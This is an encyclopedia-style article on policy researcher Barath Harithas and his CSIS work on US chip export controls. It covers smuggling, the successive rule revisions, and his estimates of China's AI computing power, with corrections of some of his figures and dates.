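# Barath Harithas: Career and Research on Chip Export Controls at CSIS

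## Career, post at CSIS and co-authors

Barath Harithas is a policy researcher who wrote about United States export controls on advanced computer chips at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. CSIS now lists him as a former senior fellow in its Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business. His publications there ran from April 2024 until at least February 2025. They cover chip smuggling, the repeated revision of the US rules, the computing power that China can gather for artificial intelligence (AI), and the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips.

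Harithas wrote while Washington was tightening its chip export controls almost every year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, dates the first controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019 and the first on AI chips to 2022, with stricter versions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) estimated that the rules had grown by several hundred pages in thirty months. In December 2024, he and Andreas Schumacher wrote *Where the Chips Fall*, a practical CSIS guide to the changes.

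On 12 March 2025, an institute at Peking University published an abridged Chinese translation of Harithas and Schumacher's (2025) guide in its digest of foreign think-tank writing. The editors recommended the guide for explaining why US officials had kept amending their rules.

### Career

The fullest public account of Harithas's earlier career is one sentence at the end of his report *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, which CSIS published on 9 April 2024. He was then a non-resident adjunct fellow with the CSIS Project on Trade and Technology. Before that he had held several public service posts in Singapore, where he worked on the US-China relationship, international trade and AI standards. Singapore later fell into the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, so his criticism of how that tier was treated partly concerned a country whose public service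 he had worked in.

His author notes do not mention his education, the Singapore agencies that employed him or the years he spent there. CSIS does not say when he joined or left, and it lists no later post.

The dates of his senior fellowship therefore have to come from bylines and staff lists. He was still an adjunct in April 2024 but a senior fellow by 12 December 2024. CSIS called him a senior fellow again in February 2025, but by March 2026 his name was missing from its *Staff and Experts* list for his department, so he left at some point between those dates. The label beside his photograph on the CSIS website does not narrow these dates, because CSIS puts his latest title on everything he wrote. He appears as a former senior fellow even beside the smuggling report, which he wrote as an adjunct.

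The "Scholl Chair" in Harithas's title is part of the programme's name, and he never held the chair. Translators at Peking University mistook it for a second post and introduced him as a senior fellow who also chaired the international business programme. William Reinsch held the chair until January 2025, when CSIS (2025) named Philip Luck, a former deputy chief economist at the State Department, to succeed him and direct the Economics Program.

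### CSIS and the Economics Program

CSIS is a private, tax-exempt institution that describes its research as nonpartisan. It takes no policy positions and attributes the views in each publication to the author alone, so the recommendations in these papers are Harithas's. CSIS paid for the smuggling report and the AI Diffusion report from its general funds, with no direct sponsor.

The name of his programme reflects a merger. CSIS launched a stand-alone Economics Program under Matthew Goodman, a senior vice president, to study the role of economics in foreign policy and national security. It grew out of four decades of work by the Simon Chair in Political Economy. CSIS later merged the programme with the Scholl Chair, and the work continued under the longer name. The old programme can look as if it was closed because CSIS moved its web pages to a section for former programmes. CSIS lists no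 report from the old programme after 27 September 2023, and Harithas's author note of December 2024 uses the merged name, so the merger probably happened between those dates.

The merged programme is part of the Economic Security and Technology Department, which CSIS still described as newly established in January 2025. According to New India Abroad's *Navin Girishankar named president of CSIS Economic Security and Technology Department*, CSIS created the department to bring several programmes together around economic and technology policy that affects national security, with AI and semiconductors among its main subjects. Girishankar came from the Commerce Department, which administers most export controls, where he was senior counselor to the deputy secretary. The department's other units include the Strategic Technologies Program and the Wadhwani AI Center.

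The programme has continued to study export controls since Harithas left. CSIS's *Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business* page lists export controls, sanctions and investment screening together as one of four research areas. In November 2026, Kate Koren and Kevin Kurland published an analysis there of new US controls on remote access.

### Publications and co-authors

Harithas has written or co-written at least six CSIS publications. The earliest is the April 2024 smuggling report, which follows illicit chips from purchase to final shipment. CSIS's page for the report lists him as the only author.

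*From Reaction to Strategy* is a short essay, also his alone, in a departmental collection called *Staying Ahead in the Global Technology Race*. It is undated, but Harithas probably wrote it in the second half of 2024, since the collection was meant for "the next administration" and he does not mention the new controls of that December. The essay condenses the smuggling report into advice for officials and adds an argument about priorities. Chips are small and valuable, and 609 of Nvidia's leading AI chips fit in one freight box. A top-end machine for printing chips fills 13 truck-sized containers and needs the maker's support long after the sale, which makes it very hard to smuggle. Harithas therefore argues that enforcement should concentrate on the equipment, and above all on stopping China from manufacturing advanced chips at scale. He thinks controls on the chips would at best raise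 China's costs in the short run.

The argument is persuasive for whole machines but weaker for the spare parts and design software that Harithas also listed as priorities, since small components are as easy to transport as chips and software doesn't need to be shipped. His other two recommendations were to approve trusted sellers and shippers in advance, instead of blacklisting suspicious ones afterwards, and to work out common controls with allies even where their interests only partly matched.

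*Where the Chips Fall*, the guide he wrote with Schumacher, followed in December 2024. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper he wrote alone, compares the computing power of the United States and China. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across all kinds of mental work. The paper is also undated, but Harithas treats figures for the end of 2024 as projections and links to the paper in his February 2025 report, *The AI Diffusion Framework*. He wrote that report alone too, and it examines how the three-tier rule would affect countries in the middle tier.

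The remaining piece, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, is a commentary by Lin and Harithas on what companies had to do to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule and a companion rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. It is undated but cannot be from before January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule.

Harithas wrote four of the six pieces alone, including the two longest, and none of the people named in these papers was a frequent co-author. Schumacher, who comes closest, had been a visiting technology fellow in the same programme but had left that post before the guide came out. Harithas also thanked him for suggestions on *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Fang-Wei Lin shares one byline with Harithas, with Lin's name first, and CSIS gives no job title for Lin there. Catharine Mouradian, a program manager and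 research associate, has no byline with Harithas, but he thanked her in the February 2025 report for her help with it.

### Basic concepts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules. It oversees most US export controls, as Gregory Allen, Emily Benson and William Reinsch explain in CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. A company that wants to sell a controlled item abroad applies to BIS for a licence. For some destinations BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which Harithas describes as an automatic no. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a buyer in one foreign country may need American permission to pass a chip on to another.

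The goods at issue are mostly AI accelerators, chips built for AI calculations. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics and which can do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 was the standard model when Harithas was writing, and he put its price at roughly $40,000. Google, AMD, Intel and Amazon have their own accelerators, and Huawei makes the Ascend series in China.

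Compute is the computing power available to train or run AI models. One way to measure it is to count arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Harithas puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and early 2024, at around 10²⁵ FLOP. In the AI Diffusion Rule, US officials set the frontier at 10²⁶, ten times as much.

The speed of a chip is a different quantity, the number of operations it performs each second. The two are easy to confuse because engineers write speed as FLOPS, with a prefix for size: a petaflop machine performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and an exaflop machine 10¹⁸. In *Securing the AGI Laurel* Harithas credits an H100 with 4 petaflops. A simple division connects speed to the size of a training run:

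time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second)

At four petaflops each, 25,000 H100s perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. Real training takes far longer, because four petaflops is a peak rate for low-precision arithmetic and chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. The calculation still shows why a country with slower chips can make up some of the difference by using more of them.

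The quality of the chips a factory can make depends on its process node, the generation of its manufacturing technique. Chipmakers name nodes by a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area and usually more computing for the same electricity. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. The US controls of 2022 set the threshold for advanced processors at 14 or 16 nanometres.

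To reach the smaller nodes, chipmakers depend on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced machines for the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres. EUV light is hard to produce. The Dutch company ASML makes it by firing lasers at droplets of tin in a vacuum, and Harithas notes that less than 1 percent of the energy from the source reaches the wafer. He put the price of a state-of-the-art EUV machine at $350 million.

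Chinese chipmakers had no access to ASML's EUV machines when he was writing. They could still print finer patterns than DUV normally allows by using multi-patterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same wafer. This takes longer and spoils more chips than a single EUV exposure, but it works with machines that Chinese factories already had.

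## How US chip export rules were evaded and revised

*Where the Chips Fall* covers three rounds of US rules, from 2022, 2023 and 2024. Harithas and Schumacher explain each revision by failures in the previous rules, which they sort into three kinds. Technical gaps arose when officials chose a poor measure of what makes a chip useful for AI. Legal circumvention meant changing a product or its place of manufacture to stay within the letter of the rules. Illegal evasion was mostly smuggling. The guide's account of the first two rounds largely matches the BIS texts, but it gives the wrong month for the first and misdescribes the main threshold of the second.

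### The 2022 thresholds and the A800

In the first round of controls, BIS restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips, the software and machines needed to make them, and the components needed to build those machines. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. US officials still wanted American companies to sell less advanced chips to China, a policy known as "small yard, high fence", so they had to define an advanced chip in numbers.

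BIS released the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October, and its controls on advanced chips took effect on 21 October. Harithas and Schumacher mistakenly date these controls to September 2022, perhaps because Sullivan made his remark that month.

Under that rule a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two thresholds. One was for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and BIS set it at 600 gigabytes per second. The other was for processing speed, which BIS scored like this:

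score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip reached the threshold of 4,800 if it could perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

Interconnect speed matters because thousands of chips share the work of training a large model and must keep exchanging results. Harithas and Schumacher think BIS relied too heavily on interconnect speed. Developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and a manufacturer could understate a chip's interconnect speed or sell chips with adjustable interconnects.

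The control covered only chips that reached both the computing and data-transfer thresholds, so Nvidia avoided it by reducing data-transfer speed alone. The A800, a version of Nvidia's A100 for the Chinese market, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a version of the H100, at 300. Harithas and Schumacher classify this as legal circumvention, although it exploited the same weakness that they list as a technical gap.

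### The 2023 revision

BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023. Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around that test, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of chips redesigned to fall just under a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

The A100, for example, must have reached both 2022 thresholds, or Nvidia would not have needed the A800 as a substitute. The A800 must still have scored at least 4,800 for processing, or Nvidia would have had no reason to slow its links.

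| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 or more | 400 |
| Processing score | 4,800 or more | 4,800 or more |
| 2022 rule (both tests) | Licence required | No licence required |
| 2023 rule (no interconnect test) | Licence required | Licence required |

The 2023 rule renamed the processing score total processing performance (TPP). According to the guide, BIS also cut the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. It did not. BIS kept what BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* calls the "preexisting performance threshold" and added a second route to control, based on how much processing a chip packs into its area:

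performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applies the strictest controls to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever their density, and to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92.

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the density limit of 5.92 if its die is no larger than about 270 square millimetres. Three such chips match the TPP of one chip at the old threshold of 4,800, so without the test a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from unrestricted parts.

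If BIS had simply lowered the TPP limit to 1,600, the rule would have covered many more chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5. It needs no licence under the 2023 chip thresholds, but it would have needed one under the lower limit. Harithas and Schumacher mention density, but as an addition to a lower general threshold. They also wrongly give the figures in "Giga operations per second". A TPP of 4,800 means 300,000 billion operations a second at 16 bits, not 4,800 billion.

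BIS also created a lower tier for data-centre chips just under the main limits. A company could export these to China after notifying the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said it had simplified the calculation for 2023 to a version with two tiers and six cut-off values.

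The remaining changes dealt with evasion through other countries. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so BIS required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. Harithas and Schumacher add that BIS extended the restrictions to 43 more countries. By default, it would refuse licences for those under a US arms embargo and grant them for most of the others.

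### Multi-patterning and the Mate 60 Pro

The 2022 rules on chipmaking were meant to stop Chinese factories from producing advanced processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. In September 2023 it emerged that Huawei's Mate 60 Pro smartphone contained a 7-nanometre processor. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced chipmaker, had produced it without EUV machines.

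SMIC used multi-patterning on DUV machines, a method that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, had already used for its own early 7-nanometre chips. Harithas and Schumacher call the phone the most dramatic sign that US officials had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. The phone proved that SMIC could make such a chip, but it was weak evidence of whether SMIC could make large AI accelerators cheaply or in quantity.

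After American diplomacy in March 2023, the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of ASML's most advanced DUV machines and of tools useful for multi-patterning. This made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to expand, but they kept the machines they had already bought.

### The 2024 revision

BIS issued two more rules on 2 December 2024. Allen and Goldston (2025), also writing for CSIS, report the same central measures as the guide: limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a wider Foreign Direct Product Rule and 140 additions to the Entity List.

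BIS added the memory limits to close a gap in its rules, which had concentrated on how fast chips calculate. An accelerator sits idle when its memory cannot supply data quickly enough. HBM reduces the delay by stacking layers of memory and joining them with thousands of vertical connections. Harithas and Schumacher wrote that it raises bandwidth more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second for conventional memory to 3.35 terabytes per second. BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E, an enhanced second-generation version, and everything newer. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors depended on Samsung's supply.

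Harithas and Schumacher suggest that controlling HBM could work better than controlling GPUs alone, because few companies can make it. In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 percent of the market, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent. But HBM is small and easy to carry. Harithas's enforcement essay favours controls on bulky machines, and by its reasoning HBM should be about as easy to smuggle as accelerators.

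The Foreign Direct Product Rule gives BIS authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS extended it to more chipmaking tools because companies had found a legal way around the earlier controls. A toolmaker barred from shipping a machine from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory could sell the same machine from an overseas plant, as long as no Americans helped make, sell or service it. Under the 2024 rules, according to the guide, a single American chip could be enough to bring foreign equipment under US control. BIS also restricted some tools used for both old and new generations of chips because of concerns about multi-patterning.

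The Entity List additions mostly targeted companies that had helped Huawei while appearing independent of it. They included the investment firms JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital and chipmakers such as SwaySure. The list could not cover companies that officials had not yet identified, and officials had similar trouble with connected factories. SMIC had joined an advanced factory to an older one with an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so the two worked as a single plant. BIS told sellers to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

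Smuggling had meanwhile grown to include whole servers, with some orders worth more than $100 million. BIS responded by giving exporters eight new warning signs to look for and requiring them to check that goods would not be diverted.

### Proposals for compliance

Six weeks later, on 15 January 2025, BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It feared that some chip designers were misstating their designs' capabilities when ordering from outside manufacturers, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). TSMC had made chips that reached Huawei through intermediary companies. The rule lets foundries export a logic chip made at 14 or 16 nanometres or below without a licence only if a trusted party attests to the chip's performance.

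Lin and Harithas warn that this affects far more than AI accelerators. A foundry that cannot get a reliable attestation may be unable to export even a slow chip. They advise foundries to collect performance data and vet every design customer, and designers to seek authorised status as soon as possible. Companies that package finished chips should apply for approval and consider moving that work out of China. Chinese designers cannot obtain approval, so Lin and Harithas suggest they use approved packagers from other countries. The advice draws on Lin's experience as a lawyer at TSMC, one of the companies with the most to do under the rule.

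The two authors doubt that BIS can check all the information it demands, much of which companies report about themselves. They call export controls "speed bumps" and say the controls can delay China but will always have gaps.

Harithas's earlier report on smuggling divides it into four stages and identifies 11 possible tactics. Harithas argues that officials underestimate the problem because they consider each tactic separately, while smugglers can combine them. To help inspectors check goods before they disappear, he proposes approving sellers and shippers in advance. The scheme would include digital shipping documents that are harder to forge, and shippers would have to tell BIS when a consignment failed to arrive on time, so that inspectors knew where to look. He also proposes regional teams of BIS staff and local customs officers.

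Later evidence supports Harithas's view that smuggling was widespread. CNAS (2025) found that six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, with totals for 2024 ranging from tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Harithas's scheme would give BIS new reports to investigate, but CNAS says the bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. The scheme would also do little to stop buyers who receive chips lawfully from renting them to Chinese companies.

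### Allies and investment at home

Harithas and Schumacher concluded that the controls would succeed only if other countries took part. Japan and the Netherlands had adopted equivalent restrictions, and Washington had offered exemptions to Germany, South Korea and Singapore to encourage them to join. Harithas and Schumacher saw political instability as one obstacle, especially after South Korea's brief declaration of martial law in December 2024. They also warned that American tariffs could drive allies away. The Foreign Direct Product Rule adds to this tension, because it lets Washington impose its rules on foreign companies whose governments have not agreed to them.

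In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell accept that denying China the most advanced chips makes sense for national security, but argue that controls cannot replace support for domestic research, training and manufacturing. Lost sales to China leave American companies with less money for research, while the restrictions give Beijing more reason to fund its own industry. If Chinese firms develop good alternatives, allied participation in the controls will matter less because China will no longer need to buy from the allies.

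Their evidence for that last step is uneven. Huawei's return to advanced phones is a real commercial result, but they also rely on laboratory announcements about new transistors and carbon nanotubes, which do not show that anyone can manufacture such devices at scale. China was also subsidising its chip industry heavily before the controls, so it is hard to tell how much of its later progress the controls caused.

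The two positions are compatible. Lin and Harithas themselves say that protecting America's technological lead should come before pursuing the strictest possible controls. Allies can help the United States gain time, and investment at home determines whether it uses that time.

### Chip sales and enforcement since 2025

US policy on sales to China tightened and then loosened. In April 2025, Washington restricted exports of the H20, an Nvidia chip previously available to Chinese buyers. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), BIS began considering H200 applications case by case in January 2026, subject to security conditions. Chips shipped to China through the United States also carried a 25 percent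 tariff.

Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July. By then Beijing had also become an obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The first H200s reached China in August under Beijing's own case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

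Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Harithas and Schumacher had described Washington trying to keep chips from China while China tried to get them, but in 2026 Washington was licensing a powerful chip and Beijing was limiting imports of it.

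Officials did not relax enforcement to the same degree. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a February 2026 law firm briefing, describes enforcement as a consistent priority across administrations, with legal risk now extending to freight forwarders, banks and data-centre operators. But three people told The Information, for its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pushed staff to speed up approvals. The status of the foundry rule was also uncertain enough that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS in August 2026 to make clear that it remained in effect.

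Chinese companies could use restricted chips without importing them by remotely accessing data centres abroad. Lin and Harithas had expected the AI Diffusion Rule to close most of this loophole, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced a new rule on remote access. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also narrowed the ways foundries can show that a chip is exempt. Citing the risk of diversion, it added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.

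## Estimates of China's computing power and its likely strategy

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Harithas argues that US export controls are about AI and that semiconductors are only the means. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and he reports expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. The United States restricts chips to slow the growth of China's compute, and uses industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad to increase its own. Harithas therefore wants to judge the controls by the difference in compute between the two countries. He thinks analysts alternate between praising and condemning the controls because they lack an agreed measure.

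Harithas cares less about national totals than about whether China can gather enough compute for at least one laboratory to match the best American ones. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country can manage with fewer warheads than its rival. The comparison is loose, because a small arsenal can do unacceptable damage whatever the other side has, while a small cluster of chips only trains a smaller model. Harithas also reports a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a century. If they are right, a close second place would be worth little. National totals still matter somewhat, since a country needs compute to run its models for the public as well as to train them.

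### Accelerators at the end of 2025

Harithas projected how many accelerators each country would have by the end of 2025:

| Country | Category | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI laboratories and large cloud companies | 13.26 million |
| United States | Other data centres and smaller cloud providers | 1.05 million |
| **United States** | **Total** | **14.31 million** |
| China | Nvidia A800 and H800 | 0.79 million |
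| China | Nvidia H20 and B20 | 1.90 million |
| China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.90 million |
| **China** | **Total** | **4.59 million** |

He rounds China's total to 4.6 million accelerators in his text, but the total shown above the breakdown is 4.8 million. He says the United States would have 9.5 million more, which matches the higher figure; the lower one gives a difference of 9.7 million. The United States would have about three times as many either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect his argument.

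The differences in quality matter much more. Harithas notes that better American chips make the real gap larger, but he does not convert his counts into compute. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy towards China in the Biden White House, gives figures for a rough conversion in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He says Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has faster memory, so at that rate 1.9 million H20s equal only about 300,000 H100s. He also cites DeepSeek researchers who found that an Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. Even if every Ascend in the table were a 910C and every A800 and H800 equalled an H100, China's 4.6 million chips would equal about 2.2 million H100s.

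Harithas's count of 4.6 million chips leaves out smuggled chips, which he could not quantify, and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Even a few hundred thousand smuggled chips could add substantial processing power, because smugglers mostly want the chips that Washington bans. For example, 200,000 smuggled H100s would add two-thirds as much processing power as all the H20s in his count.

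His projections for the H20 and for Huawei's AI chips now look too high. The United States and then China restricted the H20. The US Commerce Department expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates 800,000. Even by Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei would have needed to make 1.1 million in 2024 to reach the 1.9 million he projected for the two years. Part of the difference may come from counting pieces of silicon as finished chips, since each 910C contains two 910B processors.

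Calling these chips "domestic" also overstates how much of them is made in China. Epoch describes a teardown of a 910C that contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

### Exaflops and numerical precision

Harithas also compares five American AI laboratories with a Chinese government target of 300 exaflops for 2025. He expected the laboratories to have the equivalent of 2.21 million H100s by the end of 2024:

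2.21 million chips × 4 petaflops = 8,840 exaflops

8,840 ÷ 300 ≈ 29

He concludes that the laboratories had roughly 30 times China's target. The multiplication is right, but the two figures almost certainly use different kinds of arithmetic. A chip performs many more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long ones. Four petaflops matches the speed that NVIDIA lists for 8-bit numbers, and that speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips calculations involving zeros. Without sparsity the speed falls by half, as the specifications in Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* make clear. The choice of precision changes the result completely:

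| H100 arithmetic | Teraflops per chip | 2.21 million chips (exaflops) | Multiple of China's 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | about 4,000 | 8,840 | 29 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 4,374 | 15 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 990 | 2,187 | 7 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 148 | 0.5 |

The Chinese target comes from the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with five other bodies in 2023. They do not specify a numerical precision, but they equate one exaflop with 500,000 mainstream server processors, or 2 teraflops each. That is a plausible speed for 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so the bottom row is probably closest to a like-for-like comparison.

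This does not show that China was ahead, because the target covers all the country's computing, including ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. Officials wanted AI computing to make up only 35 percent of it, or 105 exaflops. The ministry's total for the end of 2024 was 280 exaflops, above the interim target of 260, and 90 of the 280 were for AI (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025). None of these figures supports a 30-fold American lead. The accelerator counts, despite their faults, are a better basis for comparison.

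### Four expected Chinese moves

Harithas considers what a Chinese planner with too few good chips would do, and expects Beijing to reorganise its bureaucracy, pool compute, conceal its progress and look for technical alternatives to moving from DUV to EUV lithography.

In 2018 China's Ministry of Science and Technology absorbed duties from 15 other state organisations, and Harithas thinks the administrative work overwhelmed it. In 2023 Beijing moved many of its duties elsewhere and made the smaller ministry the executive office of a new Communist Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a trained engineer, leads both the commission and a group that approves semiconductor mergers and directs research money to private companies. Harithas expects technical advances to turn into investment quickly because Ding holds both roles, but he gives no example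 of a decision that this has sped up.

His main evidence for pooling is the National Unified Computing Power Network, which Beijing launched in 2022 to share computing across the country much as a grid shares electricity. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) reports that officials were still speeding up work on a national platform in August 2025. But a network that sends customers' work to spare computers differs from a training cluster, whose chips must constantly exchange results. To equip one laboratory, Beijing would probably have to divert chips from Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which Harithas lists as buyers of the A800 and H800.

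Beijing also passed up an easier way to build large clusters when it limited imports of the H200 in 2026. McGuire had calculated that three million H200s, split among those four companies, would let each build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest of late 2025. He thought Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 to bargain for a better chip. But Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington approved the H200, so it now seems to value self-sufficiency more than gathering compute as fast as possible.

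Harithas expected China to hide both its weaknesses and its strengths. It might disguise the electricity use of a large cluster by building it at an aluminium smelter or near the Three Gorges Dam, and the United States might then learn of major advances one or two years late. Huawei has since done nearly the opposite. In September 2025 it published a multi-year plan for its AI chips, which InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia* describes as ending "years of secrecy". Ahn Jin-ho, an engineering professor at Hanyang University, told Jo (2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*) that China may publicise prototypes to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Another South Korean engineer pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results as another reason for publicity.

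Progress by Chinese toolmakers has given Harithas's warning more support. In July 2026, sources revealed that a state-backed company in Shanghai was producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type that Chinese factories can still buy abroad. The sources would not name the company. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews's *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026). The news does not necessarily refute that forecast, because production is still small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130.

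Harithas also suggests that the 300-exaflop target may have been meant to mislead, and was kept modest enough not to alarm Washington. The target looks modest mainly because he compared it with a figure for 8-bit arithmetic.

### Routes around EUV

Harithas warns against assuming that China must repeat the West's progress from DUV to EUV lithography. In the 1980s, IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography because they wrongly thought optical methods were near their limits. Chinese companies have skipped stages before. BYD became a leader in electric cars without mastering petrol engines, and Huawei rose in telecommunications through internet calling instead of traditional telephone switches.

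Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, disputes such analogies. He argues that established carmakers neglected electric vehicles, whereas investors around the world are putting large sums into Nvidia and TSMC. A Chinese chipmaker therefore has to catch up with competitors that are also improving quickly.

Harithas lists several possible workarounds, including chips modelled on the brain, graphene in place of silicon, and training spread over several data centres. He also expects work on algorithms that need less compute, which is the idea with the most support so far. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a likely link between chip scarcity and many of the efficiency methods in Chinese open-weight models.

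Huawei's own workarounds stay close to conventional chipmaking. It connects more chips in each system and plans to stack layers of circuits vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip to use LogicFolding until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack much finer circuits.

China is also still pursuing EUV. Harithas reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips by 2026, with volume production in 2027. The 2026 target looks unattainable, since James reports that China's EUV prototype had still produced no chips in August of that year. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, which it said used 90 percent Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source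 debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. A light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and experts who spoke to Jo doubted that China could build a viable complete machine within a decade.

### The near term and 2030

Harithas thinks that, despite the controls, China can for now combine smuggled, modified and domestic chips into clusters as large as America's. His benchmark is xAI's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, and he thinks China might keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000, 500,000 or even a million GPUs. In the longer run, he expects a single model to need millions of chips, and he thinks an improvised mix will no longer be enough.

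The short-term claim is plausible in theory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Half are a version with slower memory that Huawei designed for an early stage of answering users' requests, so they are poorly suited to training. The other half equal about 500,000 H100s. McGuire put the largest data centre of late 2025, xAI's Colossus, at about 275,000 H200s. One Chinese laboratory could therefore exceed that if Beijing gave it all of Huawei's suitable chips. McGuire himself told ChinaTalk that China could "potentially" support one serious competitor this way, but that doing so would greatly harm the rest of its industry.

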